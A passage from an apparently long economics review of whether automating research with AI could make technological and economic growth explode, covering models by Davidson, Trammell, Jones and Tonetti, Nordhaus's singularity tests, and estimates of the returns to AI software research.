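Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI fully automates software research and does 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity, the point at which the model's values become infinite, within six years.

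The time is short largely because AI is already improving fast. In a model with a single technology, the starting growth rate determines how much growth must speed up with each doubling for the technology to reach infinity within six years. If the technology starts out doubling every year, its growth rate has to rise by only 18 percent per doubling, so the first doubling takes 11 months and the second about 9. If it started out growing by 2 percent a year, like the whole economy in a good decade, its growth rate would have to rise more than 300-fold per doubling. With AI's current trends, a modest net feedback could therefore put the date within a few years, but the date is also sensitive to small errors in that feedback.

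The simulation assumes that software research is completely automated, so it does not forecast when the six years would begin. It also assumes that recent returns to research in software and chips persist while both technologies improve by many orders of magnitude. If either field approached a physical limit, its β would rise and the loop would weaken.

Bottlenecks are another concern because 95 percent of the work in the other sectors still depends on people. According to Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks do not overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough, but this requires the automated share to keep rising rather than stay fixed at 5 percent.

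The result might also be too cautious. Ord points out that the technology in this model is the computational efficiency of AI systems, not their intelligence. The systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming more capable, and they would presumably do so only if it helped, so the model gives something like a lower bound. But greater capability alone may not be enough. In Tadepalli's analysis, efficiency gains increase the number of automated researchers, just as population growth increases the number of human researchers. Without those gains, the number of automated researchers is fixed, and a fixed number cannot sustain even exponential growth.

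Ord's point about delays in the feedback applies to the six-year result too. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985 how a singularity could arise if machines took over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. This argument requires the doublings to keep getting shorter without limit. If no doubling can take less than three months, because engineers have to build the new chips or train the new model, the first four doublings still take 45 months, but after that speed grows exponentially, at 16-fold a year, and never becomes infinite.

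Growth would keep accelerating if each round also brought a larger improvement than the last. Even so, the six-year figure is better read as a sign that growth could become extremely fast within six years than as the date of a singularity.

### How much research can run at once

These models assume that, as long as λ is above 0, adding researchers always speeds up progress. Trammell (2026) calls this assumption implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. With λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers in these models make progress a thousand times as fast, and a trillion times as many make it a million times as fast.

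Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to think of improvements, install them and test them, and some of these steps must wait for the results of others. Unlike a second identical factory, which makes as many goods as the first, a second team that repeats the same research adds almost nothing.

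AI research has limits of this kind too. Experiments have serial depth, meaning that part of the computation has to wait for earlier parts. More chips allow more experiments at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten each one. Coordination is another limit, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

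Trying every possibility at once would not get around this. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, too many for any computer to store, let alone test.

Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, which covers everything that lets people or machines divide research, carry out the parts simultaneously and put the results together. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example. In a simple version, the idea production function becomes

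growth of A = α · (the smaller of S and P)^λ · A^(−β)

where P is the largest research effort that anyone can use productively at one time. While S is below P, nothing changes from the standard model. Once S exceeds P, additional researchers have no effect, and progress depends on how fast P rises.

Trammell distinguishes three cases. If P grows at least as fast as research effort, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If P grows more slowly than research effort but fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of research, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If P grows only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

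In the table's example, research effort doubles whenever technology does, λ is 1 and β is 0.5. The return to research is then 2, so the standard model predicts acceleration. The last row adds a case in which P grows even more slowly than in Trammell's three cases.

| Increase in P when technology doubles | Change in the growth rate when technology doubles |
|---|---|
| 100% or more | rises 41% |
| 68% | rises 19% |
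| 41% | none |
| 19% | falls 16% |

Research effort and the return to research are the same in every row, yet the outcomes range from explosion to slowdown. A return above 1 is therefore not sufficient for software to accelerate on a fixed stock of computers, though it is necessary.

Past data provide little evidence about which row is right. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than any limit on using them in parallel. If so, S was below P throughout the period covered by economists' estimates of the return to research, and those estimates contain almost no information about P.

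P might jump when machines take over research, since copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge and can easily share code and experimental records. But even a large one-time jump only postpones the problem if the number of researchers keeps growing. Copies of the same model also tend to have the same biases. In Trammell's example, Einstein and Niels Bohr together might have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein. Developers may eventually be able to build teams of AI systems that are more varied than human teams.

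Automation can also speed up research in ways that do not depend on the number of systems. For instance, each system might get better at choosing which experiments to run. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and argues only that the usual evidence that it will happen, and especially for when, is incomplete.

Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Researchers could see how progress varies with the size of the group, at what size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size rises with better coordination tools. Because every group would start from the same point and have the same amount of time, the experiment would separate the effect of crowding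 from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

Such an experiment could give the first direct estimate of λ for machine researchers. To estimate the growth of P, researchers would have to repeat it with several generations of AI systems and tools. Experiments on the largest models also take much longer than training a small model like NanoGPT, so the results would probably make AI research look easier to run in parallel than it is. Another approach would be to examine which past improvements depended on earlier ones, since independent improvements could have been made at the same time.

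Even if limits on parallel research held technology to a constant growth rate, machines could still build more machines. Economic growth would therefore accelerate if full automation made output equal to A · K, or technology times capital. In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, the growth rate of output would then rise by the same percentage each year as technology. With technology improving by 2 percent a year, an economy that grew by 10 percent a year would reach 20 percent after about 35 years. If land and other resources kept a 5 percent share of income, growth would instead level off at 20 times the rate of technological progress, or 40 percent a year.

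## Since 2017: Tasks that resist automation, and what AI has done to research so far

Growth might fail to accelerate even if machines produced plenty of new ideas, because people would still have to do some of the work. A weak link is a task that other tasks can't replace, so slow progress on it holds back growth overall. A hospital with a perfect diagnostic program, for example, can't treat many more patients without more nurses. Kremer modelled this problem in 1993, partly inspired by the rubber O-rings whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Weak links would limit growth even if β were 0. The full-automation models don't have this limit, because machines in them can do every task.

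### What a free task is worth

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If it is 0.5, a 1 percent fall in an input's relative price raises its relative use by about 0.5 percent, so its share of total spending falls. Economists call inputs complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

Computers seem to complement the rest of the economy. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent.

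Complements limit the gains from automation. Suppose a carpenter spends ten hours on each table, two of them on sanding. If a machine did the sanding instantly and for free, each table would take eight hours, and the carpenter could make 10/8 = 1.25 times as many. More generally, making a task free raises output by a factor of 1/(1 − s), where s is the task's share of costs.

That factor is exact if tasks must occur in fixed proportions and all the freed resources move to the remaining tasks. In other cases the gain depends on the elasticity, σ. Jones and Tonetti assume that no resources move, which gives

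gain in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

In this formula, 1/(1 − s) is an upper limit on the rise in output only if σ is 0.5 or less. If the displaced workers and machines could all move to other tasks and do them equally well, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ), and the gain would be larger. The table compares the two assumptions for software, which is about 2 percent of US output, and for all cognitive labour, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third.

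| Elasticity | Free software, nothing moves | Free software, everything moves | Free cognitive labour, nothing moves | Free cognitive labour, everything moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 8.4% | 238% | 406% |

Infinite software would therefore do little for output by itself. The effect of cognitive labour is less clear. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the 19 percent figure from an essay by Charles Jones, but that figure is based on the assumption that every displaced office worker stays idle. If some of them found other work, the gain would be larger.

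Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Published estimates for capital and labour range from about 0.3 to 0.7, and the elasticity between individual tasks should be no higher than that. All the gains in the table are one-off. For growth to keep accelerating, machines would have to keep taking over new tasks, or improve the ideas behind the tasks that remain.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

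Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether information technology was about to make economic growth rise rapidly. In a 2017 draft, Nordhaus argued that this depends on whether information can substitute for labour, energy and materials in production. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering for growth.

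If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, growth can accelerate even if innovation never speeds up, and this acceleration doesn't depend on β. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which the workforce is constant, capital improves by 10 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Capital slowly takes a larger share of income, and growth rises because the part of the economy that improves quickly makes up more of the total.

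Nordhaus first looked at US consumer spending in 89 categories since 1929 and found that people did not shift their budgets toward goods whose relative prices fell, as they would have if goods were easy to substitute. Easy substitution by consumers could speed up growth, but in Nordhaus's analysis only substitution in production can make growth unbounded.

In six further tests, Nordhaus checked, among other things, whether productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information equipment in the capital stock were rising. In a 2015 version, four of the six results pointed away from a singularity. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

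The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month. It keeps three of the six tests and adds others, such as interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer soon. On 1 July 2026 its 12 indicators stood as follows.

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
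| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share of the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. Even the two "strong" results are less striking than they sound, because the lab compares recent data with 2010 levels. An indicator that was already rising before modern AI can count as strong evidence just by continuing to rise, as both of these did.

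### Measuring past automation task by task

Jones and Tonetti tried to work out how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. TFP growth then has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus all other sources of productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that it was at most −0.1 percent a year in US private business from 1950 to 2023. Capital's share averaged 0.35 and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, which together account for the observed 1.2 percent TFP growth.

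These estimates depend on how many tasks machines had taken over, which no official statistics measure. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated at different dates. Its answers imply that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, 1.7 percent of the tasks still done by people switched to machines each year.

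Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks firms automate next tend to be those on which labour is expensive because people are slow at them. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are easy for people but hard for machines. If firms had automated tasks that used little labour, automating each one would have freed fewer workers for other tasks, and the baseline would have to be larger to explain the same growth.

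Under these assumptions, if no further tasks had switched to machines after 1950, at least 87 percent of later TFP growth would not have happened. Machines would have kept getting better at their old tasks, but those tasks would have mattered less and less.

The result is fragile, however. If the true automation rate was half what ChatGPT's answers imply, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In a January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their results. The minimum advantage across the industries they studied fell from 5 points in that version to 3 in the March version.

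### Two simulated futures

The second half of the study simulates the economy's future. The simulated economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, new ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and β to 3, so their simulations include steeply diminishing returns as well as weak links.

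In the first simulation, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

In the second scenario, machines in every industry improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

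In newer simulations that Charles Jones presented in May 2026, growth is a little faster in the first case and much faster in the second, where it starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 13 percent by 2040.

Jones and Tonetti also varied whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people always have to do 3 percent of them, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. But if automation continues at its past pace, the two paths are almost identical for the next 75 years. In that case, how fast machines take over the other tasks matters more for this century than whether they ever do the last 3 percent.

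Growth can accelerate despite a β of 3 because β here applies to the stock of ideas, not to TFP. In the slow simulation, doubling the stock of ideas makes machines about 17 times as productive at their tasks. To test whether this is enough for growth to explode, Jones and Tonetti calculate a number that works much like the return to research in simpler models. Growth explodes if the number is above 1, and they get 0.95 for the slow simulation and 2.06 for the fast one. At 0.95, with population growing by 1 percent a year, growth would eventually settle at 19 percent, but would approach that rate very slowly.

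They also give a formula that approximates this number from the automation rate, the elasticity and current growth. The table uses this formula with their elasticity of 0.3. The middle column assumes that each automation rate stays constant from 2023.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Share of all tasks still done by people in 2040 | Feedback (explosive above 1) |
|---|---|---|
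| 0.85% | 16% | 0.6 |
| 1.7% (private business) | 14% | 1.0 |
| 4% (computer industry) | 10% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 3% | 4.9 |

The threshold for explosive growth is an automation rate of about 1.75 percent a year, almost exactly the historical rate estimated from ChatGPT's answers. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 would also push the slow case over the threshold. So the simulations can't show whether growth would eventually explode if past trends continued. Their finding that acceleration would be slow at first is more robust, as long as automation stays near its historical pace.

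### Whether automation will keep its old pace

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that growth will be faster than Jones and Tonetti's simulations suggest. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have much effect on them. The post predicts robots that can do most human work by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest simulation. It adds that once people are no longer the weak link, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks will no longer matter, and energy will become a more likely limit on growth.

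The disagreement is mostly about robots. AI systems have learned cognitive tasks far faster than the historical automation rate would suggest, but Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that resist automation include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Progress in software is some evidence that machines will learn such work, but not that they will do it cheaply by 2030. Charles Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since their early successes in 2005. Someone also has to build each robot, so robots can't spread as quickly as software, which a developer can copy to millions of users almost at once.

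Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes several objections to Jones and Tonetti's model. In reality, firms would aim their research at the weak links, because that is where the profits are. The model has only one stock of ideas, so it does not allow AI to improve AI faster than everything else. And AI might change parameters that they took from past data, for instance by helping scientists recombine earlier work.

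The first objection is weaker than it looks, because firms had the same incentive to automate expensive tasks throughout the past 70 years, and the measured automation rate still slowed slightly after 2000. Assuming a single stock of ideas is a more serious problem, since a technology that improves itself could depart from the historical rate even if incentives stayed the same.

Explosive growth could occur even if automation is slow in the long run. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the share of tasks done by people falls more and more slowly, but growth still becomes explosive once the economy can accumulate more capital, while wages stagnate.

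Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers acceleration distinctly possible but expects the large gains to come late, because machines first have to take over the vast majority of weak links. Electricity, computers and the internet also automated some research tasks, yet US growth stayed near 2 percent. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the latest of them.

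### Which research AI can speed up

The weakest tasks in research also limit its overall progress. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models a laboratory that has a fixed budget and divides its work between people and machines. In this model, the effect of AI depends on how many research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the other tasks limit progress.

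In the main examples, the elasticity between research tasks is 0.5 and machines initially receive a third of research spending. The laboratory can move money to wherever it is most useful. If machines become infinitely productive, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1/(share of spending on the tasks that people still do))²

where the share is measured before the change. This is the "everything moves" formula applied to research.

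| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum increase in the speed of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 9-fold |
| 75% | 36-fold |
| 90% | 225-fold |

To speed up research tenfold, AI would have to take over at least about half of what human researchers do, even if it were infinitely capable. Beyond that point, automating more tasks helps more than improving how well machines do each one. If AI took over 60 percent of human tasks, machines would have to become roughly 100 times as productive to speed up research tenfold, but at 80 percent, a tenfold improvement would nearly be enough.

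Much of the current spending on machines goes to equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, which AI cannot replace. If AI could do only half of the tasks machines do now and none of the tasks people do, the maximum increase would fall from 2.25-fold to 1.44-fold. Benjamin Jones therefore expects AI's effect to vary widely between fields. AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, since nearly all the work is thinking. In drug development and particle physics, where much of the work is experiments, even a superintelligence might bring only modest gains.

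The elasticity of 0.5 is close to the median that Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones found in 2019 across hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They estimated it from differences between human team members, so it may not describe how people and AI systems work together. Another piece of evidence is that computers have made statistical calculations millions of times faster without speeding up progress in economics by a comparable amount.

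Diminishing returns would then gradually reduce any remaining speed-up. Suppose technology is growing by 1 percent a year when AI makes research ten times as productive, and research inputs stay constant. With β = 3, growth jumps to 10 percent but falls back to 1 percent after 30 years, by which time technology has slightly more than doubled. The acceleration would last only if AI kept improving or research effort kept growing.

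Weak links can also slow growth across the economy, because slower industries limit how much rapid progress in a few fields raises overall productivity. Benjamin Jones adds that AI could still matter a great deal without a tenfold acceleration. Growth of 2.6 percent a year instead of 1.8 percent would make people about 47 times as rich after 150 years, rather than 15 times.

### Large advances on narrow tasks

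AlphaFold made it much faster to work out the shapes of proteins, an important step in designing drugs. But Benjamin Jones thinks this does little by itself to speed up drug design as a whole. Researchers still have to find a compound that works without serious side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people.

Benchmarks can help measure how many research tasks AI can take over. PaperBench, released in 2025, tests whether AI systems can replicate 20 machine learning papers and divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. According to Benjamin Jones, the best system at the time could do 21 percent of them. If machines took over 21 percent of human research tasks in the main example above, progress could speed up at most 3.6-fold. AI systems have improved since then. The benchmark is only a rough guide to original research, though, because replicating a published result doesn't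 include choosing the question.

### Mathematics, where nobody has to wait for an experiment

Benjamin Jones's model predicts the largest gains in pure mathematics. A proof needs no laboratory, patients or construction, and a program called Lean can check each step if the proof is written in Lean's language. AI can therefore do the work and much of the verification, which leaves few tasks to slow research down.

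Rapid progress on old problems is, by itself, weak evidence about diminishing returns. To estimate β, economists would need to know how much computing the successful and failed attempts used, and whether the next set of equally important problems takes more. A huge increase in research effort could suddenly lower the cost of solving old problems even while ideas were getting harder to find.

A breakthrough in mathematics does not translate directly into economic growth. If mathematics made up 1 percent of research costs, making it free would speed up overall research by about 2 percent under Benjamin Jones's assumptions. The benefits could be larger if new theorems led to better methods in other fields, but that usually takes time.

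### US productivity statistics

National figures show no acceleration in productivity growth so far. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew 0.8 percent in 2025, slightly below its recent average, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated both TFP and labour productivity growth as neutral.

Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported an AI expert's more optimistic view that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as the economy entered a "harvest phase". In this view, firms first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, which holds productivity down, and see the benefits later.

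Labour productivity can also rise because workers have more equipment. Business output grew about 1.5 percentage points faster than labour input in 2025, and TFP growth accounted for only a little over half of that gap.

These figures count against Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, in which income per person is already growing by more than 4 percent a year at the start. Actual growth has been far slower. But the figures are a poor guide to what AI has done for research, because discoveries take years to become products and most of the TFP growth in 2025 came from older ideas. Even if AI had already made all research 20 percent more productive and the benefits had arrived immediately, TFP growth would have risen only from 1.0 to about 1.2 percent, a change too small to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

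## Since 2022: Measuring the returns to AI research

An acceleration that was still confined to AI research could easily not show up in national productivity figures. AI research is also the field where diminishing returns may be easiest to overcome, because more efficient software directly adds automated researchers. Most estimates of the return to research, r, for the whole economy are well below the threshold of 1. Estimates for AI software range from below 1 to above it, and small changes in the data can move an estimate from one side to the other.

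### Counting doublings

For AI software, the level of technology is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given performance. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the computing power needed to train a model that performs as well by a factor of 700, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

If efficiency has grown steadily, r is its growth rate divided by that of research effort. In Tadepalli's main estimate, efficiency doubles 1.33 times a year. The staff of leading AI companies has doubled about 1.24 times a year since late 2022. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives an r of 1.07, just enough for acceleration.

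But AI companies also spend heavily on computing for experiments. If this computing counts for two thirds of research effort, the same as its share of research spending, then effort doubles 1.66 times a year and r is only 0.80. The table uses the same efficiency growth with four measures of effort that Tadepalli discusses.

| Measure of research effort | Doublings per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 0.30 | 4.4 |
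| Software researchers, inferred from a growth model | 1.07 | 1.24 |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 1.24 | 1.07 |
| Staff at leading companies and computing for experiments | 1.66 | 0.80 |

The right measure of staff depends on how much the leading companies benefit from research done elsewhere, which nobody has measured well.

Even 0.80 may be too high for a feedback loop that runs on software alone, because that estimate applies only if computing for experiments grows with the number of researchers. If the stock of computers is fixed and computing keeps its two-thirds weight, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26 percent, and the return to extra researchers is about 0.27. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that r is lower when only labour increases.

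### From chess programs to language models

The first estimates came from older kinds of software with long performance records. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) also cites estimates of 1.1 for linear programming, 3.5 for problem-solving programs and 1.4 for image recognition.

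In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how quickly several kinds of software improved with how quickly research inputs grew, and estimated that r was between 1 and 4. After allowing for limited computing power for experiments, they considered 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated an r of 1.2 from computer vision data, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for both vision and language models.

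| Software | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the language model estimate has a range entirely above 1. Based on evidence of this kind, Forethought estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress, compared with 65 percent for chip design and 80 percent for chip production.

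Chan and colleagues describe several ways these estimates could be wrong. AI companies rapidly increased their computing power during the years studied, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most of the estimates also omit improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who published papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields.

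Chan and colleagues also worked out how fast progress would accelerate if AI did all of the research. Ho and Whitfill's estimates, averaged over three fields, are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, though, because duplicated work should keep λ below 1. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5.

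### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of efficiency growth differ widely too. Ho and colleagues examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that the computing power needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold each year. Whitfill and colleagues put the gain at 3.5-fold a year for the whole process of building a model, and Ho put it at 10-fold in a 2026 essay. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated gains of only 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

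| Estimate of efficiency growth | Gain per year | r, counting staff | r, counting staff and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5-fold | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 1.46 | 1.09 |
| Ho | 10-fold | 2.68 | 2.00 |

The estimates differ partly because some cover only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers then improve the model with additional training, better prompts and software tools. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that these later steps add a threefold gain each year. Multiplied by Ho and colleagues' figure, that gives a ninefold annual gain, close to the highest estimate.

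However, many of the later improvements work by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. This makes each automated researcher more capable but also more expensive to run, so a ninefold gain of this kind would not provide nine times as many researchers.

The benefit of an innovation can also depend on the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining innovations yielded only a 2.6-fold gain over the period, or about 9 percent a year. If that were the relevant rate, r would be about 0.1.

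Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 has no effect unless the developer also adds compute. Past gains would then greatly overstate what research could achieve with a fixed stock of computers. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build such models. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at a fixed scale.

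The number of automated researchers depends on inference efficiency, or how little compute a trained model needs to run, but most estimates of r use training efficiency. Tadepalli prefers data on the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, this price fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. This would make r about 1.36. Because the data cover only a few models over a short period, Tadepalli averages the 3.2 figure with three estimates of training efficiency, including the estimate of 9 percent a year, which lowers r to 1.07.

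### Whether more researchers need more computers

If AI companies had far more researchers but no more computers, the extra researchers might design better experiments, or they might wait for computer time. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing. A software-only acceleration is possible if this elasticity is above 1 and r is high enough, but if the elasticity is below 1, the fixed supply of computing eventually limits research effort.

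In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. They compared this change with the amount of computing each company used per employee and estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make computing and researchers good substitutes.

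But useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the newest models. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing by the number of such experiments a company could run, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that research needs researchers and large experiments in fixed proportions. Better algorithms would not remove this limit by themselves, because they reduce the computing needed for the experiments and for the final training run by the same proportion.

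The data are too poor to choose between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had to guess many of the salaries and assumed that every company divided its computing between research and training as OpenAI did in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it largely fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. If automated researchers became much better at this, they could learn more with the same amount of computing.

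Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and computing to their research teams. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

In a small test published in July 2026, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a task on which people had spent roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent improvement. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than people did, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. This pattern comes from a single run on one small model, so it is weak evidence about research in general, but it suggests that returns can diminish much more steeply when buying more machine labour than when hiring people.

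### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

The standard equation treats enough weak researchers as equivalent to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli considers this implausible for AI research and divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing, and it includes doing them better.

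For a self-sustaining acceleration, efficiency and capability must each have a return above 1. Efficiency gains do not help with the tasks that still need people, and capability gains alone do not add automated researchers.

The efficiency return is the 1.07 already calculated. To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measure from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them.

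In METR's records, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or 2.8 times a year. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing. Tadepalli estimates from the distribution of task lengths that each doubling lets AI do 60 percent of the work that still needs people. Software progress alone would therefore cut the human share of research by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

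The effect on research depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. At that value, halving the human share raises the maximum possible research effort almost sixfold. The capability return is the number of times this maximum doubles for each doubling of research input, which is about 3.45.

Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at once in 200,000 simulations.

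| Result | Efficiency return | Capability return |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Median of the simulations | 1.07 | 2.01 |
| 95 percent interval | 0.45–2.52 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Share of simulations above 1 | 56% | 85% |

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the simulations. Only the capability return exceeded 1 in 37 percent, only the efficiency return in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent acceleration even if both returns exceeded 1.

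A more reliable result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

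The estimated capability return of 3.45 is uncertain. It depends on an estimate of how work is distributed across task lengths, which relies on only 15 tasks of more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Including tasks of more than one hour lowers the return to about 1.4. If research also needed every task in fixed proportions, the return would be about 0.5, too low for acceleration.

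### What longer time horizons add

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

In Tadepalli's formula, the faster trend raises the capability return from 3.45 to about 4.1 if nothing else changes. It does not change the efficiency return, so the overall conclusion stays the same. A horizon can grow quickly because companies use more computing or because their models do more computing per task, and neither lets a fixed stock of computers support more researchers. The new results therefore make it more likely that AI will soon be able to do most research tasks, but they provide almost no information about r.

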